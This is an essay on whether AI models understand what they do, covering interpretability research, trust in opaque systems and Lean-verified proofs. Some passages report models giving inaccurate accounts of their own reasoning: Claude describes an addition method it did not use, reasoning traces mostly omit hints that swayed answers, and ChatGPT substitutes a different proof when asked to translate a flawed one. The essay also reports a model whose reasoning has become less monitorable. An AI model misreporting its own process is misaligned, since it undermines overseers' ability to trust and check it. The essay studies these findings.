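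A connection is a learned link through which one feature raises or lowers another. For example, a model can store the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball as a connection between a feature for Jordan and a feature for the sport. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one procedure, such as addition, on many inputs.

Features are hard to find because a single artificial neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) address this by training a second network to imitate part of the original, using components that are easier to interpret because most of them are inactive at any one time. They then calculate how much each feature adds to later ones and draw the result as an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so they keep only the most influential parts. This typically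 reduces the number of nodes by nine-tenths and the behavior the graph explains by a fifth.

A feature can be active without affecting the output, just as a speedometer's needle follows a car's speed without controlling it. Researchers therefore suppress a feature in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered Austin. The graph showed one route from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered Sacramento, although the prompt was still about Dallas. A model that had only memorised Austin as the answer to that prompt wouldn't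 have switched to Sacramento.

### From a table to a clock

One of the first procedures researchers worked out in detail was modular addition, which starts again from zero at a fixed number. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 is 2. As Queloz and Beckmann tell the story, a researcher went on holiday and left a small network training on a table of such sums. It had seemed only to memorise them, but when the researcher returned, it was also getting new sums right. Power and colleagues reported this in 2022, and researchers now call it grokking. The network had also become simpler inside.

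In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that such a network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. On a clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is 240 degrees and 6 is 180. They add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

The network then has to turn the angle back into a number, and one circle isn't very good for this. Suppose that it scores each possible answer c to the sum a + b by

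cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 12)

where k is how many times the circle goes round for every twelve hours. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the numbers on either side of it score about 0.87, so a small error could make the network choose wrongly. With k = 5, those neighbours score −0.87, but the numbers five hours away now score 0.87. If the network adds the two scores, the right answer gets 2, the neighbours and the numbers five hours away get 0, and nothing else gets more than 1. The real networks combined circles for the same reason.

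The network got its training sums right both before and after the change, but only the later version could answer new ones. It had gone from something like LOOK-UP to something like EQUATION. This supports the view that what is inside a machine matters for its later answers. But the researchers tested the network on new sums first and found the circles afterwards, so the inspection explained the success without predicting it. The network was also tiny and did only these sums.

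### Getting to a diagnosis

The second example comes from a model that people used. Lindsey and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Haiku about a 32-year-old woman who was thirty weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked what one other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model's most likely answer was visual disturbances.

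This is a sensible question because the symptoms suggest preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that can affect eyesight. The prompt never named the disease. The model might have answered as it did only because medical texts with words like those in the prompt often go on to mention eyesight. In that case, the graph should have run directly from those words to the answer.

Inside the model, features for the symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, which activated features for its other symptoms. Pregnancy contributed most to the diagnosis, followed by blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, the main alternative, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease.

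This is good evidence that the answer depended on something that stood for the disease, but weaker evidence that the model understood it. A student who had memorised a list of conditions and their symptoms would also go from high blood pressure in pregnancy to preeclampsia and then to eyesight, but she might have no idea how a condition of pregnancy could affect the eyes. This experiment does not test whether the model represents how that happens.

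Lindsey and colleagues chose a textbook case, and other cases were less clear. When they described a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain. Its features for heart failure responded to the swelling, but its features for a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart received little input from any symptom listed. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses, and they warn against relying on its medical answers without an expert.

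### Ninety-five by two routes

The same model adds 36 and 59 in a way that few people would. One set of features adds something near 36 to something near 60 and gets a total near 92. Another set uses only the last digits, applying a stored rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model answers 95 because it is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

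Neither route could produce the answer alone, because the estimate is three too low and the last-digit rule fits 15 as well as 95. Together they give the right total as long as the estimate is less than five away from it.

This method is a mixture of LOOK-UP and EQUATION. The last-digit rule is a memorised table, but the model also uses it in many contexts where no sum is written out. For example, the model used it to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year of any volume is its number plus 1959, and 36 + 1959 is 1995. When the researchers replaced the rule with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

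When asked how it had got 95, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph showed no sign of it, and the features behind the answer were the same as when nobody asked for an explanation.

### One calculator for sums, months and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion adjustable numbers, answers questions such as which month is six months after August. The model represents the months as points on a circle, like the hours on a clock, so one might expect it to find the answer by moving six steps round from August, as the small networks did with their sums.

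To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February in later layers. It uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. The mechanism represents numbers as positions on circles with periods such as 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers and are unrelated to months. The circle with period 2 registers only whether the total is odd or even. When the researchers switched off the two neurons that do this, the model became more likely to give a neighbouring answer.

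To check that months and sums share a mechanism, researchers copied the relevant part of the model's internal state from one kind of question to the other. When they copied it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied it from a question about months into a sum, the model gave the right total more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were 100 too high as right.

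The adding takes place largely in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in their layer. Switching them off cut the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. Sums with months or weekdays rely on roughly half of the 28, and sums with hours rely on nearly all.

The general adder doesn't make the model equally good at every task that involves adding. For steps of up to one full cycle, it was right on 97% of questions about hours but only 82% of those about months. It answered incorrectly when asked which month is twenty months after October. When it got questions about months wrong, the researchers could still recover the correct total in 63% of the tests, so the mistake often came later, when the model converted the total into a month. It also couldn't do modular arithmetic with 7, 12 or 24 when asked explicitly, although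 it did something equivalent whenever it named the right month.

Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only counting forwards, and they didn't work out how the model turns a total into a month. Still, this is the clearest of the four cases of a language model using one procedure where it could have used a separate table for each subject.

### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz sort such findings into three levels of understanding:

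- **Conceptual understanding:** the model has a feature that links the many ways in which one thing can appear, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does.
- **State-of-the-world understanding:** it has connections between features that match facts about the world, such as the one between Michael Jordan and basketball, and it can keep track of changes.
- **Principled understanding:** it has a compact circuit that replaces many separate facts with one rule, as the network did when it stopped memorising sums.

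The diagnosis belongs on the second level because it relies on stored links between one disease and its symptoms. EQUATION would probably belong on the third, since its formula covers every case in LOOK-UP's table and many others.

The third level is the easiest to question. A pocket calculator also has a compact circuit that can do any sum that fits on its screen, but few people would say that it understands arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that a network has to find its rule through training, whereas an engineer builds the rule into a calculator, but this difference in origin doesn't make the network's circuit any more like a grasp of why the rule works. A more promising answer is that Llama's adding circuit is connected to features for months, weekdays and hours, so the model can detect when a question calls for adding, whereas a calculator's user has to decide that.

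### A jury with no foreman

Queloz and Beckmann (2026) describe language models as polyphonic, meaning that many mechanisms of uneven quality work in parallel on the same answer. They argue that it is a mistake to look for one place in a model where its understanding resides. They compare the model to a trial whose jury changes every morning. Each day's jurors read the notes on a table, add their own and go home. Some are experts, and others judge witnesses by their manner. Nobody is in charge, but on the last day the jury has to give a single verdict.

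They call parts of a model "sound circuitry" when those parts mirror the structure of a subject closely enough to give reliable answers within some range of cases. By their definition, a model understands what it is doing when sound circuitry produces its output. The model has to contain the circuitry, activate it in response to the question and apply it correctly, and the circuitry's result has to outweigh the results of other mechanisms.

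A model can therefore fail at a task even when it contains a mechanism that can do it correctly. In one experiment, a language model had a circuit that correctly judged whether an argument was valid. The model was still less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "vegetations" and "institutions" than one about apples being fruits, because other mechanisms responded to how plausible the sentences were. In another experiment, strengthening a model's reliable mechanisms for matching brackets raised its accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

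Queloz and Beckmann also report new work with André Freitas, not yet published, on the Manhattan model whose answers implied impossible roads. They found an accurate map of the streets inside it. On hard journeys, such as those with forced detours, the model represented its own position on the map too weakly and could lose track of it. If this is right, the invented roads were poor evidence that the model had no map. A passenger would be just as lost either way, but the difference matters more to an engineer, who would try to repair the way the model tracks its position and leave the map alone.

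Good results can also be misleading. Researchers trained GPT-2 to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and it did so reliably. When they examined the model's internals, they found that it relied partly on actors' names, which happened to go with good or bad reviews in its training data. Changing a name often reversed the model's classification. A finding like this would let a buyer choose between two models with equal scores.

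### Several circuits for one task

The strongest evidence against the idea that each ability is located in only one part of a model comes from Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They used a standard exercise in which a model completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could do this with all the others switched off, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set.

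The researchers found two sets of connections, one of 1,158 and one of 1,289, that each got every example right by itself. The two sets had only 96 connections in common. The researchers then found twenty such sets, and the more they found, the fewer connections all of them shared. They also found a set of just three connections, none of which was necessary, because whichever one they excluded, they could find another set that worked.

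*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests the opposite. In models that copy sequences of common or rare words, the circuits for different kinds of word looked different, but the connections that most of them shared were enough to recover at least 99% of a full circuit's accuracy in all but the smallest model. The two results may be compatible. Chen, Jin and colleagues rewarded their search for avoiding connections it had already used, so they found how different two circuits can be. The other experiment found what circuits have in common without that reward.

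These searches may also find a set of connections that can do a task with the rest of the network switched off, but that the network doesn't normally use. And the same parts may serve many tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that in one family of models, under one method of searching, the circuits for any two tasks shared most of their large components, and the circuits for a logic task and the exercise with names were identical. The overlap was small when the researchers compared individual neurons.

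Queloz and Beckmann warn that when a known good circuit is inactive, the model may still be answering well by another one. They add that a method may be sound as a whole even if part of it is a crude rule, as when a model gets 95 by combining a last digit with a rough estimate. Both warnings are reasonable, but they make it harder to show that a model doesn't understand something, because a defender can always suggest that a good circuit is hidden somewhere. That suggestion should count for little until somebody finds the circuit.

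### Explaining and doing

GPT-4o could explain a rhyme scheme but failed to follow it. Claude had the opposite problem with 36 + 59. It got the sum right but described a method it hadn't used. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this is because Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, while its method of adding developed as training adjusted its internal numbers to give better predictions.

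The model's explanation could mislead someone who used it to predict how the model would do on longer sums, though it did no harm here because the answer was right and the method it describes works. Carrying works for numbers of any length. But to add 4,836 and 2,759 with a rough estimate and a last digit, the model would need an estimate within five of 7,595, an error of less than a tenth of one percent. It might have another mechanism for the middle digits, but its account of carrying the 1 is not evidence that it does.

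### How far the findings reach

Most of these results describe a model's behavior on a narrow task, and each graph of Claude describes a single answer. The graphs also come from an imitation of the model. Ameisen and colleagues' best imitation of a small test model chose the same next piece of text as the original only about half the time, on prompts that excluded the easiest ones. The researchers add corrections for each prompt to make the outputs match, but two systems can give the same output by different methods. The graphs also don't show why the model moves information from one word to another.

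Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. The preeclampsia case therefore doesn't show that Claude usually reaches its diagnoses with a disease as an intermediate step. On the other three-quarters of the prompts, the model may have used a jumble of rough associations, or a clear method that the tools missed.

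The experiments on the original models are more convincing because they don't depend on the imitation being accurate, but some of them amplify features far beyond their normal strength. Claude claimed to be a bridge when its Golden Gate Bridge feature was set to ten times its maximum, and Feucht and colleagues had to amplify the features of Llama's adder tenfold to steer its answers. A feature that controls the output when amplified this much may have a smaller effect at its normal strength. Switching neurons off avoids this problem, which is one reason the result about the 28 neurons is persuasive.

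The models are also old or small by the standards of late 2026. Queloz and Beckmann reply that if a small model can form sound circuitry, a larger one should be able to as well. They add that larger models tend to generalise better, perhaps because they have room to learn rare tasks that a small model neglects. This makes it plausible that today's largest models contain such circuits. Researchers would have to look inside a given model to find out whether it uses a sound circuit for a particular job, and the largest models are the hardest to examine.

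Freeborn accepts that networks can understand things but describes their understanding as fractured. Queloz and Beckmann dislike the word because it suggests that something has broken, whereas parallel mechanisms can make a model more accurate and robust. The disagreement is partly about tone, since both sides think that models have separate mechanisms that don't always work together. Queloz and Beckmann also say that current models coordinate their abilities less reliably than people do.

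Some fractured understanding may be fixable. In one experiment, researchers compared a model trained to reason in steps with the simpler model it came from. The simpler model could already plan, check and backtrack, but it didn't do these things at the right moments. A small program that chose the next step and nudged the model towards it closed most of the gap between the two. If poor timing is often the cause of fractured understanding, a model that fails may need better coordination more than new knowledge.

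Evidence about a model's circuits won't persuade someone who thinks that understanding requires consciousness. She can accept that Llama adds with 28 neurons and that Claude's answer depended on a feature for preeclampsia, and reply that the man in the Chinese Room could carry out the same steps on paper without understanding them. The experiments show what a model's answers depend on. They weren't designed to answer her objection, but they can help a buyer judge which of two models will still be right when the questions change.

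## Whether to trust a system whose success is unexplained

People who call an AI model a black box may mean that it doesn't understand its subject or that people don't understand how it works. Searle's Chinese Room supports the first complaint. A hospital that refuses to buy a program because nobody can explain how it works is making the second. Either complaint can be justified when the other isn't, and fixing one problem may not fix the other.

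### The machine's understanding and ours

LOOK-UP is very easy to follow, but few people would say it understands falling objects. Chen and colleagues expect any good account of understanding to help explain what, if anything, such a table lacks.

The taxi model that seemed to invent roads in Manhattan is the opposite case. In 2024 its makers concluded from its mistakes that it had nothing like the true street map. If Queloz and Beckmann are right, the map was there all along, and only researchers' knowledge of the model has changed. An accurate map may not be enough for understanding, but whatever grasp of Manhattan the model had predates the map's discovery.

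A system is opaque when its users can't follow how it reaches its outputs. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, start from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, on which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't then know everything in it that bears on whether its result is justified. A program such as EQUATION can therefore be clear to a physicist who reads its code and opaque to a customer who sees only "19.6" on a screen.

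Durán and Formanek distinguish two ways a process can be opaque to a person. She may have no access to the steps, perhaps because the computer discards them too quickly, or she may have access to every step but be unable to check them all. Language models are mostly opaque in the second way to the people who run them. The model's file contains every number it uses, but checking a single word of output by hand would take thousands of years. Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque if no human could ever follow it completely.

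### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone found out how it works. They still prescribe lithium to stabilise mood, although its mechanism is uncertain. Few people would say that patients should have gone without these drugs until someone could explain them. Those who defend trusting a system on its results think we should treat opaque AI models the same way, and ask for evidence that they work before asking how.

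Medicine also shows that a convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and much of the tissue around it, because they believed that taking more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that it didn't. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting to protect them. The people who took the supplements had more lung cancer and more deaths than those who didn't, and the researchers stopped the trial early. About half of the drugs that reach the last stage of testing fail there, although each had a theory behind it.

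The comparison with drugs is a good argument against refusing to use an accurate model merely because nobody can explain it. But a drug is easier to test than a language model. Every aspirin tablet contains the same compound, and doctors give it for a short list of complaints. A company may replace its model several times a year, and users can ask it about anything. If each new version counted as a new drug and each kind of question as a new disease, very few uses of a chatbot would have passed a trial.

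Drug trials measure whether patients do better with the drug than without it, which is what doctors want to know. Tests of diagnostic models usually measure how often the diagnosis is right. Even an accurate model might not help patients, for example if their doctors ignore it or no treatment exists. The comparison with drugs therefore supports trust only in models that have been through something like a drug trial.

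### Reliability from more than one source

Durán and Formanek offer a more developed defence of trust on results. They call it computational reliabilism, and it adapts the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. A scientist is justified in believing the result of a computer simulation if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if she can't follow its steps. Unlike traditional reliabilists, they also expect her to have reasons for thinking that the simulation is reliable. She can get these from four sources:

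- **Verification and validation:** she checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and that its results match measurements of the real world.
- **Robustness analysis:** she checks whether simulations built in different ways agree.
- **A history of successes and failures:** she looks at how the techniques in the simulation have done in earlier projects.
- **Expert knowledge:** specialists judge whether the assumptions and results are plausible.

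Two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy illustrate robustness. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other divided the country into a grid and moved people between the cells. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the grid version infected 5–10% more of the population. That agreement is some reason to believe the predicted date, but it is weaker evidence because the researchers gave both simulations the same starting conditions, and a mistake in those would have affected both.

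Part of verifying a simulation is checking the program against the equations scientists wrote for it. This step has no obvious counterpart for a language model that diagnoses disease, because nobody wrote equations for how it should do that. Durán has since extended the theory to algorithms more broadly, but trust in a language model has to depend mostly on the other checks. Durán and Formanek also admit that they can't say where the demand for reasons ends, since a scientist could ask whether each check is reliable too. Nearly every theory of justification has this problem, and looking inside the machine doesn't avoid it, because the tools for looking also need checking.

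Maya Krishnan, whose 2020 article opposes the demand for interpretability, takes the same side. These defenders respond to the complaint that people don't understand the machine by arguing that people don't need to if they have enough other evidence. This argument doesn't depend on the machine itself understanding anything.

### What 300 correct cases prove

Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic model on 300 patients whose diseases are already known for certain, and the model gets every one right. If it fails on a share p of such patients and the cases are independent, the chance of a perfect record is

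(1 − p)<sup>300</sup>

A model that failed 1% of the time would have a 0.99<sup>300</sup> chance, or about 4.9%, of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure, and a model that failed more often would have a smaller chance. So if a model has no failures in 300 such trials, statisticians would say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%.

As a rule of thumb, the limit after a perfect record is 3 divided by the number of cases. The hospital would need 3,000 cases without an error to lower the limit to one in a thousand, and three million to lower it to one in a million. One mistake among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Twenty correct answers were enough in the earlier calculation with two machines only because the buyer already knew that her machine had one of two failure rates.

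The cases also have to be independent. Ten scans from each of thirty patients aren't 300 independent cases, since a model that handles a patient's first scan well will probably handle the other nine well too.

The most important condition is that later patients come from the same population as the 300. Even then, the average can hide a weakness. If 2% of the hospital's patients have an unusual form of their disease, the test would include about six of them, and six correct answers are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% on patients like them. The 1% figure is therefore little reassurance to a doctor whose patient has the unusual form. If the test included none of these patients, it gives her no direct evidence about how the system performs on them.

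A reliable system can fail when the population of cases changes. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) describes the first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its engineers had reused navigation software that worked on Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to the rocket's sideways speed into a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 4 never produced a number that large, but Ariane 5 did. More Ariane 4 flights would have improved the software's record without revealing the fault.

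Humphreys thinks that a sufficiently serious mistake can also destroy a system's claim to reliability while barely changing its success rate. In Durán's example, a face-recognition program nearly always identifies the right suspect but once places an innocent person at the scene of a crime. Durán defends reliabilism by arguing that such errors occur when a check on the program was inadequate, incorrect or missing. Trying to prove formally that the rocket's software could handle every possible speed would have exposed the problem.

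A missing check is much easier to identify after an accident than before it. Durán's reply saves the theory that reliability justifies trust, but only by requiring more than a good record. Humphreys seems to confuse how often a program fails with how much harm a failure does. One wrongful arrest barely changes the estimated failure rate, but it may still be a good reason to stop using the program, because a rate that is tolerable in sorting holiday photographs can be intolerable in a murder trial. Someone who cares only about correct results can accept this by counting some errors as much worse than others.

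### The doctor's unusual patient

Queloz and Beckmann argue that no amount of data about results can replace the question of what a machine understands. They call this the reintroduction argument, because they think that anyone who drops the concept of understanding will end up bringing it back. The argument concerns the doctor with the perplexing case, and runs roughly as follows:

1. The model's record can't tell her how far to trust this diagnosis, because she doesn't know which past cases resemble her patient's.
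2. She therefore has to ask about the process that produces the diagnoses.
3. Any property of that process that would justify her trust is part of what philosophers mean by understanding.
4. So she is asking whether the model understands the disease, whatever words she uses.

They support the third step with examples. She might ask whether the model's answer would change if the cause of the disease were different, which is how causal theories define understanding. If she asks whether the model still does well when the details vary, she is asking about something like Hills's cognitive control. She might also ask whether the diagnosis agrees with the model's answers about the disease's complications and treatment, since other theorists identify understanding with seeing how things fit together. If she asks whether the model has replaced many separate cases with one rule, she is using the theory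 that understanding is unification.

The first step is the strongest part of the argument because, as the calculation with 300 patients shows, the doctor can't use the right failure rate without knowing which group her patient belongs to. But she can often check the diagnosis itself instead. If the model suggests a rare disease and a harmless blood test can confirm it, the suggestion is worth following up even if the model is usually wrong about such cases. The argument applies mainly when no such test exists or the treatment can't wait.

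The third step doesn't show that a machine has to understand a disease before the doctor can reasonably trust it. A blood-sugar meter's reading changes with the patient's blood sugar, whatever the patient's age. The meter therefore responds to the right cause and works across varied cases, but nobody thinks it understands diabetes. Philosophers have proposed so many marks of understanding that almost any useful property of a process will match one of them. Queloz and Beckmann claim only that the doctor will partly recreate the role of the concept, which is fair.

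### Could varied testing do the same work?

Someone who wanted to avoid the concept of understanding could measure reliability under many different conditions. As in the proposed tests of moral competence, the hospital could vary old cases in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the order of the symptoms, and in ways that should, such as the patient's blood pressure. Queloz and Beckmann also recommend such tests, as partial evidence of understanding when nobody can examine a model's insides.

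In 2025, Suhana Bedi and colleagues tested whether language models rely on familiar answers to medical questions. In 68 multiple-choice questions, they replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which became the correct choice. All six models they tested did worse. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points and Llama 3.3's by about 38. Such options may be harder for people too, so the drop may not be entirely due to reliance on familiar answers. Still, the results would help a hospital choose between the two models without having to decide whether either understands medicine.

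Queloz and Beckmann could reply that Bedi's team had to know which changes shouldn't matter. This is true, but it only shows that whoever designs a good test must understand medicine, not that the machine must. Once the test exists, a technician with no opinion about machine understanding could run it and compare the scores.

Varied testing can't cover every patient, so the doctor may still have one who is unlike anyone in the tests. Looking inside the model doesn't remove that difficulty. Queloz and Beckmann say that the preeclampsia experiment justifies only local trust, for that type of diagnosis in that type of case. The doctor would still have to decide whether her patient's case is of that type, which she couldn't tell from the record. A general mechanism such as Llama's adding circuit would help her more, because it works on many kinds of input, but researchers haven't shown that any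 model has such a mechanism for diagnosis.

Measured reliability can therefore serve much of the purpose that Queloz and Beckmann assign to the concept of understanding, but it is less helpful for deciding what to test next. A tester who asks what a model has grasped about a disease will think of changing the cause while keeping the usual wording, and someone who only counts correct answers may not. Grote takes a similarly practical view in *The Allure of Simplicity*. He thinks opacity is a problem in medical AI to the extent that it threatens a model's ability to generalise and good decisions by the doctors who work with it.

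### Models that people can read

Another response to opacity is to use models that are simple enough to read, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She objects to building a model that nobody can follow and then using a second method to explain it. Such an explanation only approximates the original model. If it matched perfectly, the original would be unnecessary.

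One of Rudin's examples is a short set of rules that predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. Otherwise they predict none. On data from a county in Florida, they were about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial program that can use more than a hundred pieces of information. Rudin calls it a myth that there is always a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

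A readable model is easier for people to understand, but that doesn't mean it understands its subject. Rudin's three rules are closer to LOOK-UP than to a criminologist. They help because a judge can see that they leave out, say, a defendant's new job, and can consider it herself. The doctor with an unusual patient would be helped in the same way by seeing that a model had left out the strangest symptom.

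Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives but rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who could go home would have endangered patients with asthma. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the effect of asthma.

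The network was right about who had died, however, and its predictions were reasonable for patients who would receive the usual care. The danger was in using them for a different purpose. A clear statement of what the hospital had tested the model for might have prevented the mistake. But people often ignore such statements, whereas a doctor who sees "asthma: lower risk" on the screen will probably stop and ask why.

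When the opaque model really is more accurate, choosing the readable one means giving up some accuracy. Suppose the opaque model is right about 95 patients in 100 and the readable one about 90. To match the opaque model used alone, doctors would have to catch at least half of the readable model's ten mistakes without overruling any of its correct answers. They might manage this if the mistakes are as obvious as the one about asthma. For open-ended tasks such as conversation, the choice hardly arises, because nobody has built a readable model that does as well as today's chatbots.

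Explanations of opaque models have defenders too. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that they only approximate how a model works, but argues that they can still make doctors and AI more accurate as a team and help doctors justify their decisions. A 2016 experiment gives this some support. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to tell huskies from wolves by detecting snow in the background. Of 27 students, 10 said they trusted the model before they saw which parts of the pictures it relied on, and only 3 did afterwards, which suggests that even an incomplete explanation can reveal a serious flaw.

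### Asking the model to explain itself

A language model can also explain its answers in words, but the explanations come from the same opaque process as the answers, so they may not show how the model reached them. Claude's explanation of an addition included carrying the 1, which it had not done. In Chacón Sartori's experiments, good explanations often accompanied bad actions, and poor explanations often accompanied good ones. Chacón Sartori adds that training rewards models for text that people find convincing. As models improve, their false explanations may become harder to detect.

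He presents this as a problem for Rudin because, he says, she assumes that a coherent explanation is a sign of valid reasoning. This seems to misread her. She wants people to read the model itself because she doesn't trust after-the-fact explanations, so his results support her more than they count against her.

In 2024, Qiao Jin and colleagues used 207 image questions from a medical journal to measure how often GPT-4 with vision gave faulty reasons for correct diagnoses. The model chose the right answer 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for doctors. But in 35.5% of the cases it got right, its explanation was flawed, most often because it misread the image. So it gave a correct answer with sound reasons for only about 53% of the questions.

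A doctor might hope to use these explanations as a filter, accepting answers with sound reasons and rejecting the rest. Suppose, generously, that every wrong answer came with a visible flaw in its reasons. For every 100 questions, she would then reject 18 wrong answers and 29 right ones. She would accept only correct answers, but about 60% of the answers she rejected would also be correct. So even under this assumption, faulty reasons would be a good reason to check an answer but a poor reason to dismiss it. If some wrong answers came with reasons that looked sound, she would also accept some wrong answers.

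More recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but these can also be incomplete. Kevin Wu and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned only 64% of the reasons that doctors had given for their diagnoses in published case reports. Leaving out a reason is less serious than giving a false one, and the model may have had good reasons that the doctors didn't mention. But a reader couldn't tell from its account whether it had considered everything important.

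In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was B, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, so a reader relying on the written reasoning would usually have missed the hint's influence. The reasoning is still useful, because it sometimes revealed the hint and because a reader can check whether each step is valid, even if the model reached its answer another way.

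Written reasoning may become less helpful as models improve. In *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI says that the model's reasoning has become less monitorable, which means roughly that someone reading it is less able to detect what the model is doing. Astra also did very well on games without instructions, which is some evidence that it grasps new situations better than earlier models did. If both findings are right, Astra may understand its subject better than earlier models did but be harder for people to understand. A buyer who asks only whether the new model understands more would overlook that its mistakes have become harder to notice.

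## Checked mathematical proofs that nobody understands

A hospital may want to know how a model reaches its diagnoses only because it worries that some of them are wrong. In mathematics, people can separate that worry from the wish to understand, because a computer can check a proof so thoroughly that hardly any doubt remains about the theorem. If people still find such a proof lacking, they want something other than a reliable result.

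### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people, and now AI models, write theorems and proofs for a computer to check. Lean breaks each proof into very small steps, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier results by fixed rules. If one step fails, Lean rejects the proof. The kernel applies the same rules whether or not the person or model that wrote the proof understands it.

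Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, use a simple theorem as an example: x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative if x is at least −1. The proof rewrites the expression as (x − 1)²(x + 1). The square is never negative, and x + 1 isn't negative when x is at least −1, so their product isn't negative either. Lean checks each of these steps, including the rewriting. If the author wrote (x − 1)(x + 1)² by mistake, Lean would reject the proof, because at x = 0 the original expression is 1 and this one is −1.

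Authors can leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing "sorry", and they can add their own axioms. Anyone who relies on the proof should therefore confirm that it has no gaps or unexpected axioms.

### What the checker leaves unchecked

Lean doesn't check that a formal statement matches what its author meant. Its natural numbers start at zero, so by convention taking 3 from 2 gives 0, and Lean accepts a proof that 2 − 3 = 0. The theorem is correct for Lean's subtraction, but it would mislead anyone who read it as ordinary subtraction. A careless translation of a famous problem could similarly turn it into an easy one, so somebody who knows the subject has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it.

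That is usually much less work than reading the proof. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), the ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 ran to 249 pages, and each came with a formal proof. A reader who only wanted to be sure the theorems were true could have skipped most of those pages.

Lean checks only the formal proof, so it can't show that the written argument is correct. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a proof with a mistaken factorisation and asked it to translate that argument into Lean. ChatGPT instead returned a correct proof with the right factorisation. Lean verified that proof, but the original argument was still wrong.

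In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a much harder problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. The company published a paper and a Lean proof, but Bastounis and colleagues found places where the two didn't match. At one point the paper claims to control a function using four extra derivatives of another function, but the Lean proof needs five, so its result is weaker. At another point both the estimate and the argument for it are different.

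They don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But a mathematician who studies the paper to learn why the theorem is true can't assume that Lean has checked what she is reading. She is in a similar position to someone who reads Claude's explanation that it added by carrying the 1, when it had used a different method.

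Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving every ambiguity in written mathematics is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This claim is about the worst case, so people can still compare a particular paper with its Lean proof. The team did this, though they found it slow.

### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

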